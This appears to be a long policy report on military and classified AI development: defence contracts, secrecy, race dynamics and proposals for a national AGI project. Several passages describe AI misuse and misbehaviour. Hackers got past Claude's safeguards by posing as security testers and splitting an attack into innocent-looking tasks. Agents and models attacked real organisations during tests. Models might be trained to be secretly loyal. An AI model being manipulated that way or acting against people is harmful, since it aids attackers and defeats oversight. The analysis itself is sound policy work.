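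| Company | Permitted uses | Surveillance | Autonomous weapons | How the company can enforce its limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy that the department rejected | Many, including offensive cyber operations | No mass surveillance of Americans | No lethal autonomous warfare | Contract only |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans | No independent control of weapons where law or department policy requires human control | Its own filters, cloud servers and staff with clearances |
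| Google, as reported | Any lawful government purpose | Should not be used for domestic mass surveillance | Should not be used without appropriate human oversight | No veto over lawful operations |

OpenAI's criticism of contracts that rely on usage policies is fair, and Lin's findings about Claude Gov support it. A company that runs the model on its own cloud service can at least look for misuse. But a model in a distant data centre can help to choose targets, even if OpenAI is right that its model can't power a fully autonomous weapon because that would require running it on the weapon itself.

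OpenAI's limit on weapons also depends on what the department's policy requires. Michael told senators in May that the department's policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating". OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so later changes won't loosen the limit. But the published extract of the contract gives a date for only one of the department's directives. If OpenAI and the department disagreed about a secret operation, OpenAI could end the contract, but the public might never learn the reason.

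### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

The Intercept obtained a version of an OpenAI contract in which the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document shows OpenAI agreeing to a contract with the same version number on 6 February, according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026).

OpenAI and the department both deny that the clause was in the signed contract. OpenAI says the department proposed the wording in a draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the department needed more time to investigate.

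It is therefore unclear from the documents what OpenAI agreed to, but they are good evidence of what the department wanted, because OpenAI attributes the wording to the department. There can be harmless reasons to want fewer refusals. In 2025 the public version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic had to arrange suitable access. Military staff who study explosives or malicious software would probably have the same problem. But a model that rarely refuses legitimate analysts will also rarely refuse an insider with bad intentions.

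### State hackers with ordinary accounts

Governments also use commercial models without the developer's consent. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft reported that they had closed accounts linked to Chinese, Iranian, North Korean and Russian state hackers. The hackers had mostly used the models for small jobs such as translation, research and fixing code.

In November 2025 Anthropic described a much more ambitious operation, an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got into a small number of them. The hackers told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security company, and divided the attack into tasks that looked innocent on their own.

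Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude's results sometimes included passwords that didn't work or public information presented as secret, so the hackers had to check them.

Security researchers outside Anthropic criticised it for not publishing the technical traces that would have let others confirm the account. Some doubted that the attack was as novel as Anthropic suggested, since the hackers relied largely on common open-source tools. The percentage is also hard to interpret, because a model that tries thousands of passwords performs most of the actions in an attack, but the few human decisions may be the difficult part.

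The campaign shows that a capable state found a foreign company's public product useful enough to risk discovery. The hackers may have had nothing as good in their own country, and they may also have preferred an account that was hard to trace to their government.

### China's tenders, and the silence elsewhere

China's army publishes some of its tenders and contracts, so researchers can see some of what it buys. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 343 AI contracts from 2020. It estimated that the army spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

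*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines 2,857 contract award notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were still leading suppliers, but many private companies and universities also won contracts. In October 2025, Reuters reported that a dozen Chinese army tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek's models. Chinese military researchers had earlier adapted Llama. Together, these reports suggest that China's army also starts from commercial models, though it can download many of them without a contract.

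A tender shows what a military unit wants, which may differ from what it receives or uses. The most sensitive projects probably never appear in public notices, so a count of contracts is a poor guide to whether China has, say, a secret model for attacking power grids.

Even less is known about Russia. Most of the public evidence about Russian, Iranian and North Korean use of advanced models comes from companies that catch state hackers on their services. That evidence leaves out any unit that runs an open-weight model on its own computers. It also includes little about friendly governments, which Western companies and journalists have less reason to investigate.

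### What makes a state different

A military cyber unit may want a model that can break into a power company, an ability that commercial labs treat as a danger to contain. Even Anthropic, the supplier that resisted the department most, allowed offensive cyber operations. A state programme may therefore deliberately improve a model's hacking ability and remove the refusals that get in the way.

States can also combine a model with things that no customer can buy, such as intercepted messages, satellite images, weapons and sometimes secret software flaws, as the NSA had with EternalBlue. A model that helps a hobbyist only a little could help a unit that already has access to an enemy's network much more. Standard uplift tests with novices don't measure how much a model would help such a unit.

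The third difference is that states can compel companies to cooperate. The department never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, and the company survived its exclusion. China's National Intelligence Law, in force since 2017, requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. A lab's refusal can delay a determined government but is unlikely to stop one that has other suppliers, legal powers or a copy of the weights.

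Armed forces have restraints that a criminal gang or a start-up lacks. Lawyers review weapons and operations, commanders can face punishment for unlawful orders, and soldiers train to follow procedures. American policy requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Governments also have to fear retaliation. A state that released a contagious virus could lose its own citizens to the disease and then to its enemies' response, so states would probably be less willing to use such a weapon than a group that wants to die.

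These restraints depend on people having enough time and information to use them. The 13,000 targets in Iran average about 340 a day. That figure shows how much review the campaign required, but not how long anyone spent on each target, because many teams worked at once. Fudan University argues that an investigator would need to know whether a model had influenced the order of targets, its level of confidence and whether anyone had kept the logs. Without those records, a commander may be legally responsible but escape blame in practice. Deterrence has a similar weakness, because it works much better against attacks that others can trace than against quiet espionage.

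Some officials also run models with their safeguards off to learn how to make them safer. AISI's testers were doing this in July 2026 when their agents acted against real people and organisations. An outsider who saw only the requests might struggle to tell such a test from preparation for an attack, since both involve asking a model to find and exploit flaws. Within months, AISI published an account of what went wrong. A military unit that made the same mistake during a classified operation would have far less freedom to publish one.

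## Does secrecy make development safer or more dangerous?

Secrecy rules keep a classified unit from publishing its mistakes, but they also make it harder for a spy to steal its model or for a criminal to learn what the model can do. Which effect matters more depends largely on what the unit keeps secret.

### How classification works

American officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on whether its release could cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. A person first needs a clearance to read it. Investigators look at the person's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and the government then decides whether to grant the clearance. About four million people were eligible for access in 2019.

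People with security clearances can't read everything at their level. They must also have a "need to know", which means their own work requires the information. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who maintains satellites has no right to read about an army unit's hacking model. Compartments narrow access further by limiting particular information to people on an approved list. A model might fall under several compartments, such as one for the intercepted messages it learned from and another for the software flaws it exploits. A safety tester with access only to the first might never learn that another team had trained the model to attack.

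The most sensitive military work goes into special access programmes, which have their own security rules. The Pentagon admits that some exist and hides the existence of others. It must report on them to Congress's defence committees every year, but for a few "waived" programmes the defence secretary may tell only the chair and the senior opposition member of each committee. At most a dozen of Congress's 535 members are then told, and they can't ask an outside expert to assess what they heard.

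The presidential order behind this system forbids officials from classifying information to hide a crime, a mistake or an embarrassment, but the officials who apply that rule usually work for the agency that made the mistake.

### How secrecy lets mistakes through

Secrecy reduces the number of people who can notice an error. Suppose, with invented figures, that each person who examines a system has a 5% chance of noticing a dangerous flaw. The chance that at least one person notices it is 40% with ten people and 99% with a hundred. But each extra person may leak. If each has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year, the yearly chance of a leak rises from 1% with ten people to nearly 10% with a hundred. A small team can make up much of the difference in finding flaws if its members are excellent, since ten specialists with a 20% chance each would find the flaw 89% of the time. That figure holds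 only if they work independently, however, and people with the same training and commander tend to miss the same things.

Outside testers also look for different problems than developers do. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for a failure it had already seen, and AISI found a different one. A classified programme can bring in testers with clearances, but it chooses them, and journalists can't compare their findings with the programme's public claims.

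Developers can't learn from accidents they never hear about. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July 2026 that its software had attacked Hugging Face, and about a week later it said its models had targeted three more companies, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins nine days after OpenAI's first announcement. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the first disclosure prompted Anthropic to check. Two classified projects might each have kept making the same mistake.

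Secrecy gives staff who see a danger fewer ways to object. In October 2026, three researchers who said OpenAI had fired them posted that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). An employee who reveals a company's secrets mainly risks a job and a lawsuit, but someone who posted details of a classified project could go to prison. They could lawfully complain to an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) or to certain members of Congress, but many would fear losing their clearance, and with it their career.

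### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that AI makes secret government work even harder to check. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), she describes national security agencies as one black box, because Congress and the courts depend on them for information and often defer to them. AI is the other, because people can't easily tell how a model reached its answer.

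Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, finds Deeks most useful on how secrecy and hard-to-understand models obstruct particular people. A government lawyer deciding whether an operation is legal may be unable to trace the data a model learned from, especially if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not find out why an AI-powered weapon failed, how much it did without human control, or whether analysts used AI to write an important intelligence report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Officials could also avoid explaining a bad decision because the operation is secret and nobody understands the model's part in it.

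*Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) describes a lecture in which Deeks gave the example of automated cyber defence. Governments want software that can respond to an attack faster than a person could, but two such systems might escalate a clash into a real conflict almost by accident. Congress would then learn about the software after the conflict had begun.

Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box* reports that Martin Lederman, a law professor at Georgetown, asked whether AI, if it is generally accurate, differs in kind from the secret techniques that intelligence agencies already use. He has a point, since outsiders have never been able to check how an agency intercepts messages. But a colleague with the right clearance can question a human analyst about a mistake, while a model's explanation may not match how it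 produced its answer. It is also hard for outsiders to test whether a secret model is accurate, because the agency that uses it holds the records of its accuracy.

Patel accepts the diagnosis but is less hopeful than Deeks about some of the possible checks. Laws that require officials to tell Congress about covert actions suit separate, identifiable events, but a battlefield model may run all day. Legislators may also lack the expertise to judge the information they receive. Patel doubts that technology companies will restrain agencies they want to sell to. Anthropic tried to restrain the Department of Defense by refusing to drop its last two limits, and the department replaced it.

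Patel also thinks agencies could disclose more than they say they can. Congress required the government to consider releasing important rulings by the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance. Even with passages blacked out, the released rulings showed the public how some long-hidden programmes worked and whether agencies had obeyed the court.

### The biodefence projects revealed in 2001

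On 4 September 2001, the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects to study biological threats. In Clear Vision, the CIA built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and tested it with harmless substitutes for the germs. In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency built a small germ factory in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment to find out whether a terrorist could do so unnoticed. In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to re-create a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had genetically modified, to check whether the American vaccine worked against it.

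All three had a plausible defensive purpose, but it was less clear that they were all legal. The Biological Weapons Convention lets countries hold germs for protective purposes, in suitable types and amounts. It separately bans equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes", with no exception for defence. American officials argued that a model built to study a threat had no hostile purpose. Critics doubted that Washington would have accepted that explanation from another country caught testing a germ bomb.

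Secrecy made this worse. Former officials told the newspaper that even the Clinton White House had not known the full extent of the work, so nobody there could judge how the projects would look together. The United States had also left the projects out of the yearly declarations that treaty members exchange to reassure one another. In July 2001, it rejected a draft agreement on inspections, partly, officials said, to protect such secret projects.

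A foreign intelligence service that discovered the bomblet could reasonably have concluded that the United States was cheating. Soviet leaders had made that mistake in the 1970s, when they assumed that the Americans would secretly keep their biological weapons even though President Nixon had ended the programme. This was one reason they expanded the Soviet programme.

### Races against rivals who weren't racing

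Secrecy has also led the United States to race opponents who were not racing. The scientists who urged it in 1939 to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. In June 1942, Germany decided against an all-out programme. The Americans didn't know this and continued their own project, which at its peak cost 0.4% of national income in a year.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned from the Manhattan Project in late 1944, after he learned that there was no German bomb to deter. Daniel Ellsberg writes in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that officials threatened Rotblat with deportation to stop him telling colleagues why he had left. Secrecy doesn't fully explain why others on the project stayed, though, because they could have learned the same thing.

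Ellsberg had taken part in the next such race, working at RAND in the late 1950s on how to survive a surprise attack by Soviet long-range missiles. Air Force and CIA analysts expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred by about 1960. An intelligence estimate in 1961 put the number at four, compared with about 40 American missiles. Officials classified this estimate above Top Secret, so many people went on planning for a missile gap that did not exist. By then the United States had rushed to build missiles, and it did not slow down.

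These races are weaker evidence for openness than they seem. Soviet secrecy and boasting caused the original error about missiles, and American spy satellites, also secret, helped correct it. When an American official publicly announced the true balance in October 1961, he humiliated the Soviet leadership and may have made the Cuban missile crisis more likely. American analysts had also made the opposite mistake by expecting the Soviet Union to take much longer than it did to build an atomic bomb. Knowing more about a rival doesn't always help, because a team that knows exactly how close its competitor is may take greater risks.

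### What secrecy protects

Keeping a model secret makes its weights harder to steal. A thief can't look for a model without knowing it exists, and dividing the work into compartments limits how many insiders could copy it. But theft is still possible. Soviet spies penetrated the American bomb project despite its compartments, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, only four years after the United States. The NSA lost its EternalBlue exploit despite its secrecy rules.

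Some information is dangerous even if nobody steals it. Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. The genetic sequence of a deadly virus is a data hazard. A general idea can be hazardous without any details if thinking of it was the difficult part. An attention hazard arises when people draw an enemy's attention to something that was already public. For example, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in a 1999 memo that his side had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying publicly that they worried about how easy the weapons were to make.

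Tests also need some secrecy. A developer that knows the exact questions can train a model to pass them without making the model safer. A good test of hacking or virology may also contain instructions an attacker could use. Testers can still publish what a test covers without publishing its questions.

Finally, a government may want to avoid alarming its competitors. The Soviet Union's public success with the Sputnik satellite in 1957 helped convince Americans that they were losing a race. An army that announced a much better hacking model might likewise prompt its rivals to spend more on their own.

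### The testing framework of August 2026

Both sides of the argument appeared in an American dispute over rules for testing frontier models. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Donald Trump signed an order for "voluntary" federal oversight on 2 June 2026, after shelving a nearly identical draft in May. The order asked developers to submit major new models to the government 30 days before release, and gave officials 60 days to decide how the reviews would work.

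The White House said in early August that it had finished this framework, but did not publish it. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, the tests and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and several companies met officials on 4 August. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, described the White House and the companies as working on secret safety measures. What the companies agreed to, if anything, is not public.

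The government has good reasons to classify the tests. They might reveal which attacks it fears most or which ones it could detect. Semafor's opinion column *View* argues that early access to models could help the government with cyber attack and defence, work it would want to keep private. But the column also points out that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, and says there is probably little in the framework to hide yet. If so, secrecy mainly protects the government from criticism of a weak test.

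Hiding the general procedure is much harder to justify. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that opposes abuses of presidential power, sued on 1 September for the framework, the names of the companies taking part and the legal basis for the reviews. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, claims on its behalf that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. That overstates what a voluntary scheme formally allows. But a lab that saw what happened to Anthropic might not feel free to decline, and outsiders can't judge how much pressure it is under without seeing the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that only the big companies have read the rules.

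The two sides reached an agreement about the documents in September. The White House's cyber office later declined to produce key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Yet the administration has been open about the accord it signed with six companies that month. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, a Romanian summary of a Reuters report, lists the accord's published deadlines, including 31 December for hiring an outside auditor.

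The government's own AI testers have become less open too. The Associated Press reports in *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) that officials at CAISI, now called CAISSI, were asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had also stopped publishing its research. Critics worry that politicians could soften or bury its findings. Others think that being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money. It needs the money, because its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. More money would improve the tests, but the public still couldn't tell whether someone had changed the results.

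### Which secrets the arguments justify

A government can hide how a dangerous capability works, that it exists, how risky it is, or what has gone wrong with it. The ratings in the table are judgements about how well each argument for secrecy supports hiding each of these.

| Reason for secrecy | How it works | That it exists | Its risks | Its incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing theft | Strong | Some | Weak | Weak |
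| Containing hazardous knowledge | Strong | Strong if the idea is new | Some | Technical details only |
| Protecting tests | Strong for the questions | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Not provoking rivals | Some | Some | Some | Some |

Most of the arguments support keeping weights, working exploits, laboratory procedures and test questions secret. Secrecy means fewer people can find errors in them, but publishing them would help attackers directly, and nobody could take them back.

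The case for hiding a capability's existence is weaker, partly because rivals can often guess. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He worked out why and urged Stalin to start a bomb programme. Companies already announce which of their models are good at hacking, so an army that admitted to having such a model would tell its rivals little. The case for secrecy is stronger for a weapon nobody else has considered, because revealing it would give rivals the idea.

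A government can usually describe a risk without explaining how to cause the harm. OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity but withheld the names of the products it had broken into. Mediafax reports that the White House similarly repeated an official assessment that recent AI discoveries in cryptography pose no immediate, widespread threat to security. But outsiders have to take such statements on trust unless someone independent has seen the evidence.

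Safety incidents are the hardest thing to justify keeping secret for long, but they are also what officials have the most reason to hide. A short delay in disclosure makes sense while others could still exploit the same flaw. Publishing an accident may also give rivals clues about what a programme is doing, but they may draw worse conclusions if they discover it themselves. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats plan to use the new Congress to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and a business group wants to make such reports mandatory. Companies are easier to scrutinise than government programmes because the public hears about at least some of their accidents.

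Secret agencies can also warn only the people who need to act. The Soviet military largely failed to do this at Sverdlovsk. The NSA did better with EternalBlue, reportedly warning Microsoft about the flaw after learning that someone had taken the exploit. This gave Microsoft time to release a fix before the leak, without revealing to the public how the NSA had used it.

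## Would a single government-run project be safer than competing companies?

A government worried about theft from AI companies and competitive pressure between them could merge their most advanced work into one project under its control. Supporters often compare this to the Manhattan Project. The project would aim to build human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence, which would far surpass people. It would make the commercial labs part of a state programme and probably classify most of their work. The same engineers would still develop most new capabilities, but the government would decide what to do with them.

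### Three calls for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had fired, made the best-known case for a government project in June 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028, that the leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and that a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He meant this mainly as a forecast, but he also thought such a project was the only sane option.

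Leopold Aschenbrenner doubted that any private company could withstand a full Chinese espionage campaign, and RAND expressed a similar doubt when it defined its highest security level. He also feared that competing labs would rush past warning signs, whereas a single project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to work on safety, for example by delaying a training run for three months. He thought a superintelligence would be the most powerful weapon in the world, and that a government bound by courts and a constitution, rather than a chief executive, should command it. He admitted he was not confident that a government would manage the job well. He is also an AI investor, as Axios noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

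Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Aschenbrenner had wanted a lead partly so that the project could slow down, whereas the commission described a programme whose purpose was speed.

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) asked how a government-run project could work, interviewing more than 100 specialists over a year. They run Gladstone AI, the consultancy that thinks Chinese spies have already got into the leading labs. American agencies don't spy on American companies, so Beijing may at times know more about a lab's progress than Washington does.

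Putting the government in charge would not quickly fix the labs' security weaknesses. Former special forces operators said that an attack costing $20,000–30,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for more than six months. One Taiwanese company makes 70% of the small chips that monitor and manage servers, and an attacker could use these chips to get into the servers. Moving production to the United States would take years, so a project that started in a hurry would have to rely on the same suppliers as the labs.

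Harris and Harris spoke with 12 current or former lab staff and report that researchers typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence at 10–80%. They still want the United States to move fast and to disrupt rival projects while building its own. That makes caution difficult, because a rival that expects sabotage has reason to hurry and retaliate. They acknowledge that tampering with an adversary's models could cause escalation or make those models uncontrollable. Most of their sources are anonymous and much of the text is blacked out, so outsiders can't check the most alarming claims.

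### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how competition could make developers careless. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum, µ. Each then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

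A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2 will both stay at complete safety if neither knows anyone's ability, even its own. A team that cut its safety by one percentage point would raise its chance of winning by half a point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and each of those wins would now carry an extra 1% risk of disaster, which cancels out the gain.

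If each team knows its own ability, a weak team can tell that it will probably lose unless it takes risks. In equilibrium, each team's safety is half its ability. The stronger team still wins. Its ability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and a disaster happens one time in three.

If both teams know both abilities, the leader can set its safety level no higher than its lead in ability without falling behind. Suppose the abilities are 1.5 and 1.2. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If it had known only its own ability, it would have chosen 0.75. When both abilities are known, the average chance of disaster over all possible pairs is 5/12, or about 42%.

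The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any ability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this table, the risk increases with more teams, more enmity between them and, surprisingly, more knowledge of the teams' abilities. But when ability matters much more than cutting corners, and teams know only their own ability, adding teams can reduce the risk because a weak team is less likely to win. When ability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's ability than only their own.

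In the model, a merger seems to make disaster less likely, but much of the benefit depends on enmity staying the same. Suppose five American companies and one Chinese project compete with an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, and no team knows its own ability or any other team's. The chance of disaster is 67%. Merging the five companies leaves two teams and cuts the chance to zero. But two national projects might well fear each other more than companies do. If enmity rose to 1, the chance would be 50%, so the merger would reduce the risk by only a quarter as much.

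The model makes some important assumptions: the first team to finish wins everything, nobody steals anything, no regulator sets a minimum level of safety, and complete safety prevents disaster with certainty. A lone team in the model would have no reason to cut corners and so would never fail, but a real one could take every precaution it knew of and still lose control of its AI. The model is therefore a good argument against races among many teams, but it provides no evidence about whether a government would be competent.

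### Forethought's comparison

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note its authors call rough, compares one Western project with several. A single project would end most racing between Western companies. But teams inside it might still compete, and regulation could slow the companies without merging them. Competition also has some safety benefits, since rivals examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

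A single project could ease or worsen the race with China. Pooling all Western compute might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But a larger project would probably be more bureaucratic, and China might respond by centralising its own work or even blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically hard to stop, even with a comfortable lead.

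Forethought is also unsure whether centralising would improve security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the intelligence agencies, but it would also be the most valuable target in the world. If it grew large enough, it might have more buildings and staff to protect than several smaller projects combined. Forethought concludes that centralising would probably do more to stop weaker thieves from stealing model weights than to stop China, which would try harder.

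The note's clearest argument against a single project is about power. No rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose abuses, and the public would probably get worse access to advanced AI. The project would also be closer to the president than any of several companies could be. A small group might use the project to seize permanent control, perhaps by training models to be secretly loyal to them. The government could reduce these risks by letting companies adapt and sell the project's models and by writing limits on its power into law. But it could later drop these policies, whereas several companies would have to keep competing to survive.

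The paper's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, though it calls the answer very unclear. It argues that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share its models with many companies. Or several companies could keep working but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

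### Replies to Forethought

Critics of the note replied that each extra project is another chance for something to go badly wrong, and that one uncontrolled AI may be enough to cause disaster. This is the unilateralist's curse again. But the argument depends on a single project training fewer risky models or checking each one better, and one large project could train just as many as five small ones.

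The critics also doubted that a government could secure several projects as well as one, since a thief only has to break into the weakest. That seems right if all the projects hold similar models. Some added that the projects should be compared at the same level of capability, not on the same date. Several slower projects might reach a dangerous level later than one fast project would, which would leave more time to prepare.

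The most important disagreement is about loss of control. Concentrated power is a danger only if people can control the AI they build. The note puts the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many others do, and acknowledges that it does not model the trade-off. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% could accept all the note's worries about dictatorship and still prefer a single project, provided it lowered that chance. But they would also need to trust whoever the president put in charge, and several critics thought a careless appointment would make a single project worse than the companies.

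### What would a safer project need?

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no position on whether governments should centralise AI. She announces four priorities for a centralised project but lists only three. She says the project should keep assessing how hard it is to make a very capable AI pursue the goals its developers intend. It should remain able to abandon the race if it finds no safe way to finish. It should also plan from the start for what to do with AGI, including how to avoid provoking an attack by rivals. She then proposes seven safety features.

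| Feature | What the project would do |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Report dangerous abilities quickly and protect staff who object |
| Pause protocols | Set risk levels at which work must stop, and let both staff and leaders call an emergency pause |
| Board oversight | Give technical experts legal power, through Congress, to approve or block new training |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Have a team separate from the risk managers estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint |
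| Geopolitics division | Track rivals and plan for stolen weights, military threats and power grabs from within |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check whether countries keep an agreement to limit AI, perhaps inside the chips |
| Automated research plan | Limit what AI researchers may do, with more oversight as they speed up the work |

The reporting system is the most developed of these. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of abilities. The threshold for a report would be well below the threshold for a pause, so leaders would have time to act. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system the US set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence. In its first year, it cut the time these messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one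 hour. Staff who disagreed with a decision could have someone else argue their case anonymously, which would help people who can't speak publicly about classified work.

A fast warning is useful only if leaders are willing to stop. The commission's proposal to race to AGI would make stopping difficult, because every pause would look like a failure at the project's main task. Giving the board legal power would help more than an internal promise. But Forethought asks what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power, and none of the seven features would fully prevent this.

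### Is such a project inevitable?

Aschenbrenner expects frightening demonstrations of AI to change minds in Washington suddenly, as Covid did in March 2020, when the country shut down within weeks. He argues that if a government project is coming anyway, it would be better to start early.

Forethought agrees with the last step but doubts that a single project is certain. Rising training costs will reduce the number of competitors, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. Competition law also works against a monopoly. The first lab to automate AI research might gain an unbeatable lead, but a government could require that lab to sell slightly older models to its rivals.

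Another reason for doubt is that the American military depends on electricity, steel, computers and jet engines, which the government has mostly bought from private industry. The government keeps only the last steps of making a weapon secret. Nuclear weapons are the exception. If an AI model is more like electricity than like nuclear weapons, the Department of Defense can protect its own data and the systems it connects to the model without owning the lab. Maven, which combines commercial models with secret intelligence, fits this pattern.

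A frontier model differs from electricity in that a thief who copies the weights gets most of the finished product. GPT-6 Astra could also find and exploit flaws in real software with little further work. The more a model can do on its own, the less it resembles an ordinary industrial supply. These differences may justify strict security at the labs without requiring the government to merge them.

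Aschenbrenner also gives a loose definition of the government project he predicts. He says it need not involve nationalisation and might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. On a generous reading, a few more classified contracts would fulfil his forecast. His distinctive predictions are that the labs will merge and move to a secure site.

By December 2026, the US government had not publicly taken over the AI labs or started a project to build its own model. The reported charter of Trump's Super Intelligence Force covers risks to things like energy, banking and the water supply, and nothing reported about the force involves building a model (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). On 30 October, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) was still calling for the government to take over the labs. In late November, members of Congress wanted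 to restrain the labs or pause their work (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*).

The White House has compared its Genesis Mission programme to the Manhattan Project. The historian Adam Tooze, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), finds the comparison unhelpful because businessmen with large conflicts of interest now lead the field. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* makes the same contrast, noting that the government started and oversaw the bomb project. Developers have pledged $2.4 billion of compute to the Genesis Mission, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column. That is about a third of what the chips and other hardware in xAI's Colossus cost, and the companies still own and run their labs.

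In early 2025, China announced a 1 trillion yuan investment in AI infrastructure. Harris and Harris thought this could be the first step towards a nationally coordinated effort, but money for infrastructure can also support many competing companies.

Spying could still push Washington towards a takeover, as Aschenbrenner expected. In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, cited the case when he called commercial and state espionage "realities", though he did not say a state was behind it (Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*). After its first meeting, the force set up committees on incident reports, infrastructure and law enforcement, all on the assumption that private companies will keep building the models.

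## Which rules reach classified AI development now?

Most classified AI work now starts from a company's model. A rule could apply while the company uses the model internally, after it supplies the model to the military, or when a government trains a model itself. The table counts further training of an existing model as government training, because such training is the most plausible kind of secret project. Two of the rules are only bills, and one is no longer in force.

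| Rule | Company's internal model | Model supplied to the military | Model trained by government | Who sees the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York frontier laws | Partly | Only the developer's own duties | No | State officials, and the public in part |
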